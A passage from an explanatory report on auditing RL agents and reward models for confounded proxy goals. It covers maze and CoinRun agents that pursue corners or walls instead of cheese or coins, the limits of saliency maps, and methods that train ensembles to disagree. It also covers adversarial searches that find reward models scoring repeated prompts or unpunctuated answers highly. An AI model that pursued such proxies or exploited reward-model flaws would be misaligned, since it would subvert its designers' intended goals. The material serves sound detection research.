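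They therefore looked for coefficients whose signs stayed the same. In the joint regression, the coefficients of three of the six distances stayed negative and did not shrink to almost zero: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square, and the two distances from the cheese to the decision square. Across 200 random subsets of the variables, the coefficients of the two distances to the decision square never changed sign, that of the distance to the corner changed sign a few times, and the others did so much more often. A second batch of 10,000 runs gave the same pattern of signs. The distance between the decision square and the corner, which had given the strange result in the first analysis, predicted nothing on its own, and Peli and Alex concluded that its effect was a statistical artifact.

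The three stable distances alone predicted 82.4% of outcomes. Adding the number of steps from the cheese to the corner raised this to 84.1%, but with the suspicious positive sign, so a variable can improve predictions even if the agent doesn't respond to it. Removing variables was more informative. Without the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy fell to 75.9%. Removing either distance between the cheese and the decision square lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing both lowered it to 77.3%. The two distances can therefore largely substitute for each other, which makes it hard to tell from the regression which one matters. In the second batch, removing the straight-line distance between the cheese and the decision square did not reduce accuracy, so Peli and Alex were only weakly confident that it had an effect of its own.

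They describe these statistics as not fully rigorous, and part of their confidence came from editing mazes by hand. When they made the walk to the cheese longer but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent reliably became less likely to turn toward the cheese. This edit separates walking distance from straight-line distance, which almost always go together in random mazes. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

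The agent is more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese is near the corner and only a few steps away, as it usually was when the agent faced such a choice in training. This changes the list of candidate proxies, because neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes the agent well. The six-variable regression still got about 16% of the outcomes wrong. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the agent chooses its moves partly at random, but others could come from a feature that none of the 11 distances captures. The first study also looked for such features inside the network and found channels that track the position of the cheese.

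## What can saliency maps and internal inspection show?

Regression on an agent's choices can use only features that someone has measured. The trained network must contain some trace of whatever it responds to, so an auditor can also search the network for features nobody has measured. Auditors usually start with a saliency map, like those that highlighted the scoreboard in *Sonic the Hedgehog*.

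The simplest saliency maps use gradients. The auditor takes one frame of the game, x, and one output of the network, such as its estimate V(x) of future reward. For each pixel i, the auditor calculates

s_i = |∂V(x) / ∂x_i|

which is how fast the output changes when that pixel changes and all the others stay the same. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 moves the estimate from 8.00 to 8.03, its saliency is about 3. If the same change to a pixel in the sky has no effect, its saliency is zero. An alternative is to blur one patch of the frame at a time and record how much the output moves. This often works better for large objects, because changing a single pixel of one may make no difference.

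To find candidate proxies, the auditor makes maps for many frames where the output is high, notes which objects the maps repeatedly highlight, and writes down the goal each object suggests. This can reveal features that a correlation table leaves out because they never vary, such as the wall at the end of every CoinRun level.

### The actor and the critic in CoinRun

The CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues has an *actor* output, which chooses moves, and a *critic* output, which estimates future reward. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which moves the algorithm reinforces. After training, the actor chooses moves without using these estimates.

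The researchers compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The researchers used only the size of each gradient because the signs were hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. The researchers concluded that the wall seemed to affect the critic's estimates more than the coin did, but that the coin might still have some effect.

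An auditor who stopped there would have ranked "go to the wall" first. But in the test with a passable wall, the actor ran through it all 114 times. The map was informative about the critic but suggested the wrong proxy for the actor, which controls behavior. Training could not have exposed the mismatch, because both proxies require the same moves until the run ends at the coin.

A map of the actor's output, such as the probability of moving right, would cover the relevant part of the network, but it might not reveal this proxy either, because "move right" doesn't correspond to any object on the screen. If an actor moved right with the same probability whatever it saw, every gradient would be zero and the map would be blank. A real agent's map would mostly show the obstacles it has to jump over.

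### Recognizable objects inside a network

An earlier study of CoinRun had more success by looking for objects inside the network. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent until it failed only about one level in 200. They then examined a middle layer with 32 *channels*, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern appears. Let a be the layer's activations for one frame, and let F be the calculation that turns them into the estimate of future reward. The attribution to activation i is

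a_i × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂a_i dα

This method averages the gradient as the activations rise from zero to full strength, then multiplies that average by the activation. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they divide the difference between the estimate and its zero-activation baseline among the channels and positions. The researchers combined the channels into a few features and named each one based on the images that activated it most. They found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others.

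They checked some of these names by editing the network. After they removed the buzzsaw feature, buzzsaws caused failure in 12.76% of 10,000 levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the figure was 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them. So if removing a suspected feature has little effect, the network may still be getting the same information in another way.

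The coin feature is harder to interpret. The network detected coins, and they generally raised its estimate of future reward, but this doesn't establish that the agent was pursuing them, because in training a coin was also a sign that the end of the level was near. When researchers later ran the same network in levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent ran right and ignored the coin unless it happened to hit it. Those levels also lacked two squares that had displayed the agent's speed in training, so the coin's position was not the only change.

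Hilton and colleagues had noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, which could distort attributions. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and the map would show the wall as lowering the estimate. The signs may therefore mean little, as with the overlapping distances in the maze regression.

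The features were also much harder to recognize when training was less varied. Two researchers rated the networks' features and, on average, considered about 20% interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. The study presents these subjective ratings as illustrative. It proposes a *diversity hypothesis*, that interpretable features tend to arise only for aspects of the environment that vary enough in training. If this is correct, inspection may work worst for confounded features, because many of them never varied in training.

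### Testing claims based on saliency maps

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used saliency maps to judge whether game-playing agents made decisions for the right reasons, and found that the maps helped non-experts reason about the agents. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how other researchers had used such maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

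Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind by changing the state of the game. Moving an object within the game creates a normal image, unlike blurring part of a frame, which creates one the game would never display.

Their first test used Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim the ball at a gap, or "tunnel", in the bricks, and the saliency map did highlight a tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the highlight depended on where the tunnel was.

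In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. The researchers altered the score display in four ways, such as keeping the score fixed or making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the score's saliency barely changed. The correlation between the changes in reward and saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it.

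The third claim, based on watching the maps, was that enemies are more salient when they are close to the agent. Measurements from 1,000 frames did not support this. The correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies, and from −0.06 to 0.04 when the researchers moved the enemies.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploration but can't explain behavior alone. They recommended stating what the agent has supposedly learned and what it should therefore do, so that an experiment can disprove the claim. This practice spread slowly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only two earlier studies that analyzed agents' saliency maps systematically and quantitatively.

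### When nobody knows what to look for

A saliency map helps an auditor who is still listing possible confounds only if it draws attention to features that nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added a tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on this signal, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as reliant if it switched more than 85% of these images to the class that had the signal in training, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10% for each of the signals.

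They tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, a measure of how much a classification depended on a user-defined concept, and a ranking of the training images by their influence on a result. The table gives results for plain gradient maps and the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant classifier on tagged images, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
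| Normal classifier on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Reliant and normal classifiers, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The second row shows the risk of false alarms. Maps of classifiers that did not rely on the tag resembled the ideal map almost as closely as maps of classifiers that did. For dogs, they resembled it more closely.

The third row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem in this case. The scores are less decisive. The paper treats scores between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two classifiers' maps did differ. But an auditor usually has no normal classifier for comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't mark a tag that isn't there. The maps were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers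 knew what to look for.

A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, gives more direct evidence. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and warned one group about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a spurious signal was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. With a warning, only people who saw the concept-based explanation rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

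Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected signal and making the map for the class associated with that signal. Finding such images is easier when an agent's confounded feature appears in every training level, because the training frames already contain it. The auditor still has to recognize the feature among everything else the map marks. Grouping errors can help with this, as it did when Wang and colleagues planted the same three kinds of signal.

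Newer systems automate the search for what the explanations have in common. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five correlations in training recordings, and classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. Its system clearly identified three of the four, but for the fourth it reported a continuous sound when the planted sound was wind. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that had not learned a shortcut. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a system that proposes a feature, tests whether a vision model depends on it, and revises the hypothesis if the test fails. Its benchmark has 130 models with planted dependencies of 18 kinds. The system also found previously unreported dependencies in existing models.

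These results are more encouraging than the 2022 ones, but they come from classifiers, where a feature affects one answer at a time. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current methods. According to the paper, sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features, show promise when the spurious feature is simple but often fail on data unlike the training data.

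Auditors can measure how well a tool works by training several agents with different known goals and asking colleagues to identify each agent's goal from the tool's output. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses this design with four goals in the game Ms. Pac-Man.

### Checking a guess with edited inputs

A learned reward function is in one way easier to check than a policy, because an auditor can give it any situation and read off a single number. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict reward from two images of a small grid, before and after a move. A goal block appeared in one of two corners, and the agent earned 1 point for covering it. Predicting the reward correctly requires using the first image to locate the goal, but the gradient map showed that the network responded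 almost entirely to the second image.

The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, since the agent hides the block by standing on it. They tested this with images that the game would not normally produce. When they removed the block, the output was close to 1, though the correct reward was 0. When they added a second block and put the agent on one of the two, the output was close to 0, though the correct reward was 1. With many blocks, the output was strongly negative, so the network was subtracting reward for visible blocks.

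The maps also gave a useful lead in Seaquest, an Atari game, where they highlighted the score display. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the predicted rewards became much noisier. In Breakout, the map highlighted the ball, and removing the score had no effect. Breakout updates its score one step after the reward, too late to help with the prediction.

Even a confirmed error in a reward function may not change what an agent does. In a grid with two goal blocks, the faulty function gave very different rewards from the correct one, but agents trained on either did almost equally well. Reaching a block still scored higher than not reaching one. The fault would matter if the grid contained an object that destroyed all the goal blocks, because the faulty function would reward the agent for going to that object.

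Inspection of the maze agent shows how a confound can lead a researcher to misname a feature. Comparing two mazes that differed by one wall revealed several channels associated with particular directions. When channel 73 was strongly active at a decision square, the path to the cheese went right in 98% of mazes with the cheese in its usual region, so "the cheese is to the right" would have seemed a good name for the channel. When the cheese was elsewhere, the path to it went right in only 33% of such cases, but the mouse still went right 98% of the time, usually toward the corner.

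Setting a similar channel for "up" to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upward. It is weaker evidence that the channel represents the top right corner as a goal, because the mouse rarely needs to go up in those mazes, so weakening any upward push would probably help.

### Policies that people can read

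Designers could avoid much of this interpretation by training a policy that people can read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a *decision tree* directly with PPO. The tree selects each move through a series of yes-or-no tests. In the paper's grid environments, a test might be whether there is lava in the square ahead.

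In DistShift, one of these environments, the agent must get past lava to reach a goal, and neither the lava nor the goal moves during training. SYMPOL solved it consistently. When the researchers read the tree, they found that it mainly kept an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. A new tree trained with random positions learned to identify the goal and solved the changed levels. Neural network policies trained on the original level failed in the same way, but nobody could have seen this by reading them.

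The example has limited generality. DistShift was built to test for misgeneralization, so the researchers knew what kind of fault to look for. An agent that gets stuck also counts as a capability failure under the measure Langosco and colleagues used in CoinRun, so although the tree clearly revealed a shortcut, it did not show an agent competently pursuing another goal.

Readable policies can also perform worse. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better. The last column is for trees of up to eight levels, which the researchers made by training a neural network and then copying its behavior.

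| Task | SYMPOL tree | Neural network | Tree copied from a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | −57 | 241 | −150 |
| Pendulum (swing a pendulum upright) | −323 | −191 | −854 |
| LavaGap (cross a gap in lava) | 0.953 | 0.760 | 0.799 |
| DistShift | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.954 |

SYMPOL matched or beat the neural network in some tasks but did far worse in LunarLander. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes, which is few enough to read, but its critic was still a neural network. The method also works best when each input is meaningful on its own, such as "lava ahead" or "speed". Marton (2026) notes in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text. A tree that split on individual pixels in CoinRun would be hard to interpret.

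Copying a trained network into a tree makes the policy readable, but the copy can lose much of the network's performance, as the results in LunarLander and Pendulum show. An auditor who reads the copy may be studying rules that the network doesn't follow. A tree trained directly on the same levels is also a different agent, so it may have learned a different proxy. It can still suggest candidate proxies to check in the network. For example, following the wall is enough to solve DistShift, so an auditor should consider that proxy for any agent trained there.

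## What does disagreement between models reveal?

Two models can do equally well on the same training levels for different reasons. Suppose one reward model for CoinRun has learned to give points for touching the coin, and another for reaching the right-hand end. They agree in every training level and would agree in any number of new levels from the same generator. But when an agent touches a coin in the middle of a level, only the first model gives points. Both models fit the training data, so their disagreement shows that the data did not determine what to reward in this case.

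*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes this with an *ε-optimal set*, which contains every function whose average error on the training distribution is at most ε. When ε is small, only new inputs can separate these functions, and the auditor doesn't have to name a feature or know the correct answers beforehand. A level where the models disagree can also serve as a decorrelation test, because the auditor can run the agent in it and see which model's scores match the agent's behavior.

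Such disagreements are common among reward models for language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task by combining five random pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The largest models for judging summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of these choices were probably near-ties, which reveal little about what each model rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also reports disagreement among identically trained reward models and attributes it to limited data and randomness in training. A disagreement is therefore a reason to look for a confounded feature, but it doesn't prove that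 one exists.

### Why a plain ensemble can miss the ambiguity

The simplest way to get several models is to train the same network repeatedly with different random seeds, but the copies may not disagree because they all have the same inductive biases. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) trained 100 classifiers on pictures of simple shapes in which color, orientation, size and shape each predicted the label perfectly. It then tested each classifier on pictures where only one of these features matched the label, and all 100 relied on color. In a second task, age, ethnicity and gender each predicted the label of a photograph of a face, and all 100 classifiers relied on ethnicity.

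An auditor who compared only these classifiers could easily conclude that the data were unambiguous. Different seeds sometimes lead to different preferences, as they did for the maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, but an auditor can't rely on this happening.

### Training models to disagree

*DivDis*, the method that Lee and colleagues introduced, trains for disagreement directly:

1. Build one network with a shared body and several output layers, called *heads*.
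2. Train every head to predict the correct labels on the training data.
3. At the same time, show the heads a second set of inputs without labels, and penalize any pair whose predictions there are statistically dependent.
4. Have a person label a few of the inputs on which the heads differ most.
5. Keep the head that gets the most of these labels right.

Steps 2 and 3 minimize

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) + λ₂ Σ_i D_KL(p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y))

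where L(f_i) is the error of head i on the training data, and I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled inputs. In the last term, D_KL measures how far a head's overall mix of predicted labels is from an expected mix, p(y). The two λ values set how much each penalty counts.

The method rewards independence rather than disagreement because two heads can disagree on every input while using the same feature. Suppose two heads sort 100 unlabeled pictures into cows and camels, and each labels half of them cows. Their mutual information is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree, because in both cases one head's prediction determines the other's. It is zero when each of the four combinations of labels occurs 25 times. A head that labeled every picture a cow would also have zero mutual information with any other head, and the last term penalizes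 this.

If all the cows in training stood on grass and all the camels on sand, one head could learn to recognize the animal and another the background. The correct label for one cow in a desert would then show which head to keep.

Lee and colleagues' main results come from data with perfect confounds, such as a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture showed a bird on its usual background. Accuracy on each model's worst combination of bird and background was 82.4% for DivDis with two heads and 34.8% for an ensemble of two independently trained networks. Using extra labels to choose between those two networks raised accuracy to only 36.0%, presumably because neither relied enough on the bird. In a task that joined pictures of digits to photographs of cars and trucks, a single label was enough to identify the better head.

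An auditor using DivDis would also keep the rejected head, because the feature it relies on suggests a candidate proxy. Neither head is the agent under audit, so the auditor still has to test whether the agent relies on that feature.

### Two reward functions for CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to an agent's goal in the game *CoinRun*. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (*ACE*), first learned from ordinary levels which situations brought reward. Its input was the last two images of the game, with a gray bar that encoded the agent's action. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward information. It moved mainly right and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level.

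The method produced two reward functions from these data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one high-scoring image for each, a choice that supplies one bit of information. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two functions, without a human choice. The researchers tested each agent in 50,000 levels.

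| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that always heads right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than the simple policy, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to its skill at avoiding obstacles. The last agent did 16.20 points better. It also went back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, so it was probably pursuing coins.

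The agent trained on the learned reward function may have done better partly because it had extra training in the new levels, which the standard agent did not. It also still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Comparing it with an agent trained in those levels on the true reward would have shown whether it missed them because of the learned reward function or because it lacked skill. The designers had also already moved the coin in the 50 unlabeled levels, which an auditor who doesn't suspect the coin's position might never do.

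### How often should the models disagree?

A method that trains models to disagree also needs some idea of how much disagreement to expect. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced *D-BAT*, which trains each new model to disagree with the earlier ones as much as possible on unlabeled data. D-BAT works best when the confounded features always conflict in that data, whereas DivDis works best when they are independent, which usually means they conflict in half of the inputs.

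Suppose that the coin is away from the right-hand end in 100 of 1,000 unlabeled levels, and two heads predict whether the agent's final position deserves a reward. If each head predicts yes for half the levels, DivDis will train them to disagree in about 500. At least 400 of those disagreements would be in levels where the coin is at the right-hand end, so they would have nothing to do with the difference between reaching the coin and reaching the end. An auditor reviewing them could be badly misled.

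Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a version of ACE that needs only a lower limit on the share of unlabeled inputs in which the features conflict. With a limit of 10%, it would find the 50 levels where the first head is most likely to answer yes and the second no, and the 50 where the reverse is most likely. It would then train the heads to disagree more confidently in those 100 levels and leave the others alone. On average over six datasets, a limit of 10% did best when the features conflicted in 10% of the unlabeled inputs. A limit of 50% did best when they conflicted in at least half, but poorly when they conflicted less often.

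On the original Waterbirds data, ACE with the 50% limit and DivDis identified the bird about equally well, with average accuracies of 92.8% and 91.0%. Their other heads identified the background with accuracies of 90.7% and 72.9%, respectively. This second difference matters in an audit, even if it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good bird classifier, because the other head must represent the proxy clearly enough for the auditor to recognize it.

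### Where do the separating inputs come from?

None of these methods can separate features that also always coincide in the unlabeled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) combined digits with photographs and varied the share of pictures in which the features conflicted. Accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points when this share was far from the one that worked best for the method, and it fell toward chance as the share approached zero.

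The auditor therefore has to find inputs where the confounded feature varies, but doesn't have to name the feature. With a level generator, the auditor can vary many constants at once, as when provoking errors, and see which changes make the models disagree.

An image generator can supply some of the missing combinations. Scimeca and colleagues trained *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures, on the same perfectly confounded images as their classifiers. The diffusion models still produced new combinations, such as shapes in colors they never had in training. The researchers then trained ensembles of 100 classifiers to disagree on the generated pictures, using five measures of disagreement. The table also gives average accuracy on held-out pictures with the same confounds as the training data.

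| Measure of disagreement | Still relied on color | Accuracy, shapes | Still relied on ethnicity | Accuracy, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain ensemble) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Adapted from DivDis | 94% | 90.4% | 98% | 88.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 89% | 80.3% | 99% | 89.7% |
| KL divergence | 75% | 61.8% | 54% | 58.8% |
| L1 distance | 79% | 67.6% | 62% | 65.5% |
| L2 distance | 78% | 69.5% | 59% | 65.9% |

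Scimeca and colleagues report that roughly 10% to 30% of the models turned away from color and up to 40% turned away from ethnicity. Results were broadly similar with real pictures that separated the features. Most models therefore kept using the easiest feature even when training pushed them to differ.

The measures that changed the most models also reduced accuracy the most. With KL divergence, average accuracy on the face task was only 58.8%, where guessing would score 50%. A candidate proxy has to explain success in training, so a model that can hardly do the training task does not represent one. Individual accuracies varied widely, so an auditor should discard the models that fit the training data badly before comparing the rest.

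*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train diverse ensembles without a separate unlabeled dataset.

### Can a diverse set still be useless?

Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. Suppose there are four new inputs and the correct label for each is 1. Consider these seven sets of predictions:

0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001, 0110

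Any two of the predictors agree on at most two of the four inputs, so the set is diverse. But none gets more than two labels right, which is no better than guessing. For n inputs with two possible labels, the proof shows that a set of 2n − 1 predictors can be diverse in this way even though none does better than guessing. All of them could fit the training data perfectly, because the training data don't constrain what a sufficiently flexible model does on other inputs.

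Real networks do better because of their inductive biases, so the choice of network matters. On two image datasets, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The best choice also depended on the unlabeled data. With one unlabeled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using an MLP, a simple network, and 56.7% using ResNet18, a standard image network. With another, the MLP reached 55.4% and ResNet18 77.0%.

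Adding more models did not make up for a poor choice. On Waterbirds, D-BAT scored 57.1% with both two and five models. An auditor would probably learn more from trying several architectures, including the agent's own, than from adding heads to one network.

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can also learn to disagree about unrelated features, as long as they do well on the training data. For example, two reward models for CoinRun might differ whenever the background is blue. If training had no blue backgrounds, the ambiguity would be real, but it might have nothing to do with what the agent pursues.

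### Turning a disagreement into a named candidate

Somebody has to work out what a head responds to, because the head itself is only a list of numerical weights. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, an undated post by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, illustrates this with photographs of tanks and forests. All the training photographs with tanks were bright, and all those without were dark. A standard classifier separated them perfectly but failed on new photographs where brightness was a less reliable guide. The researchers' software produced a second classifier that also fit the training data. They then looked at the two photographs on which the classifiers disagreed most strongly, one that the first labeled a tank and the second a forest, and one with the labels reversed. These two photographs were enough to suggest that one classifier responded to brightness and the other to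 tanks.

An auditor can do the same with levels:

1. Sort the new levels by how strongly two models disagree.
2. Put those that the first model scores higher next to those that the second scores higher.
3. Write down every feature that differs between the two groups.
4. Make pairs of levels that differ in only one of these features, and check whether the model's output changes.

If there are many disputed levels, clustering them can make the second step easier, as it does for errors. Saliency maps can also help. When two DivDis heads gave the same label to a training picture that joined a digit and a photograph, the maps highlighted the digit for one head and the photograph for the other.

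The fourth step is necessary because several feature names may fit the inputs on which the models disagree, just as several goals fit the agent's run to the end of a CoinRun level.

### Searching for disputed answers in reward models

Instead of hoping that a collection of new inputs contains a disagreement, an auditor can train a program to produce one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this for reward models that score the answers of language models. They trained a language model to write an answer y to a prompt x that maximized

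R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

where R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is another reward model, and λ is a weight, usually above 1. The answer also had to score above a threshold on R₁. Without that condition, the program could have produced answers that both models scored badly, which would not have revealed a flaw in R₁.

The disputed answers had features that people could easily name. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward accepted nonsense in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack worked in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model.

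Large disagreements were much more informative than small ones. In a separate experiment with a simulated "true" reward, the correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 for ordinary answers, but −0.70 for answers written to cause disagreement. An auditor should therefore start with the inputs on which the models disagree most.

Some of the flaws may come from gaps in the training data rather than from features that went with high ratings. For example, if nearly every answer in the data had punctuation, a reward model may have had little chance to learn that leaving it out is bad. Once the search has found the feature, the training data can help distinguish the two explanations. Bukharin and colleagues also added about 1,000 disputed answers to the training data as examples of bad answers. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

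### Errors that all the models share

The search can't find a flaw that both reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such flaws when they trained language models to maximize the average score of five reward models that had been pretrained differently. In one task, the share of an assistant's answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Three of the five reward models had the same effect when each was used alone. In another task, summaries doubled in length.

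The lists would have been hard to find in a correlation table too, because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The researchers noticed them by comparing the trained model's answers with the preference data. An auditor can make the same comparison at intervals during training and look for any feature that has become much more common, even if all the reward models score it highly.

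Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

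Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what such errors cost when several language models judge which of two answers is better. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges had an average correlation of 0.206, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding a copy of a judge trained with a different seed was equivalent to adding just 0.11 of an independent judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

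Combining strong and weak models helped more. Six frontier judges had an effective number of 1.88, which rose to 3.83 when Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open-weight models. The mixed group was slightly less accurate by majority vote than GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone (91.5% against 93.3%). An auditor looking for ambiguities may accept that loss, because a weaker model that makes different mistakes can expose a feature on which all the stronger ones agree. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of examples with trusted labels to catch errors that every model shares.

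## How are confounds found in language-model training data?

After learning to predict large amounts of text, a language model usually trains on two other kinds of data. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers and a label showing which one somebody preferred. A *graded task* is a prompt with a program that scores the result, such as a bug report with tests that the repaired code must pass. Neither kind usually comes from a short generator program that an auditor can read to find constants. People and other language models wrote most of the prompts and answers, so the regularities come from their habits.

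Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the product of three steps:

Pr(p) · Pr(A, B | p) · Pr(y | A, B, p)

Someone writes a prompt p, language models write the answers A and B, and a rater chooses between them, which gives the label y. A confound can enter at each step. The prompts may all share a feature, as in Gopher's worked examples, which always had two unknowns. The two answers may always share a feature, so we can't tell from the labels whether raters like it. Or the raters may choose answers because of a feature the designers don't care about.

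Movva and colleagues call a feature a *measurable preference* if it differs between the two answers in a pair, and an *expressed preference* if it predicts which answer wins. They compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instructions. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, which was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differed mainly in content. An auditor can check which features differ before anyone labels a pair, which serves the same purpose as listing the constants in a level generator.

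In a table of preference pairs, each row is a pair and each column is the difference between its two answers on one feature. If the answers are in random order, a feature of the prompt can't predict the winner by itself, because both answers have the same prompt. It can only help when combined with a feature of an answer, such as "the request is harmful and the answer refuses".

### A pipeline that proposes and tests features

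Text has far more features than a maze, so Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose them. Their pipeline, UNMASK, has five stages. The counts are for MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs.

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five features per batch. It writes each feature as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first. This produced 625 candidates.
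2. The pipeline merges duplicates, and a second language model checks that each line of code matches its description. This left 172.
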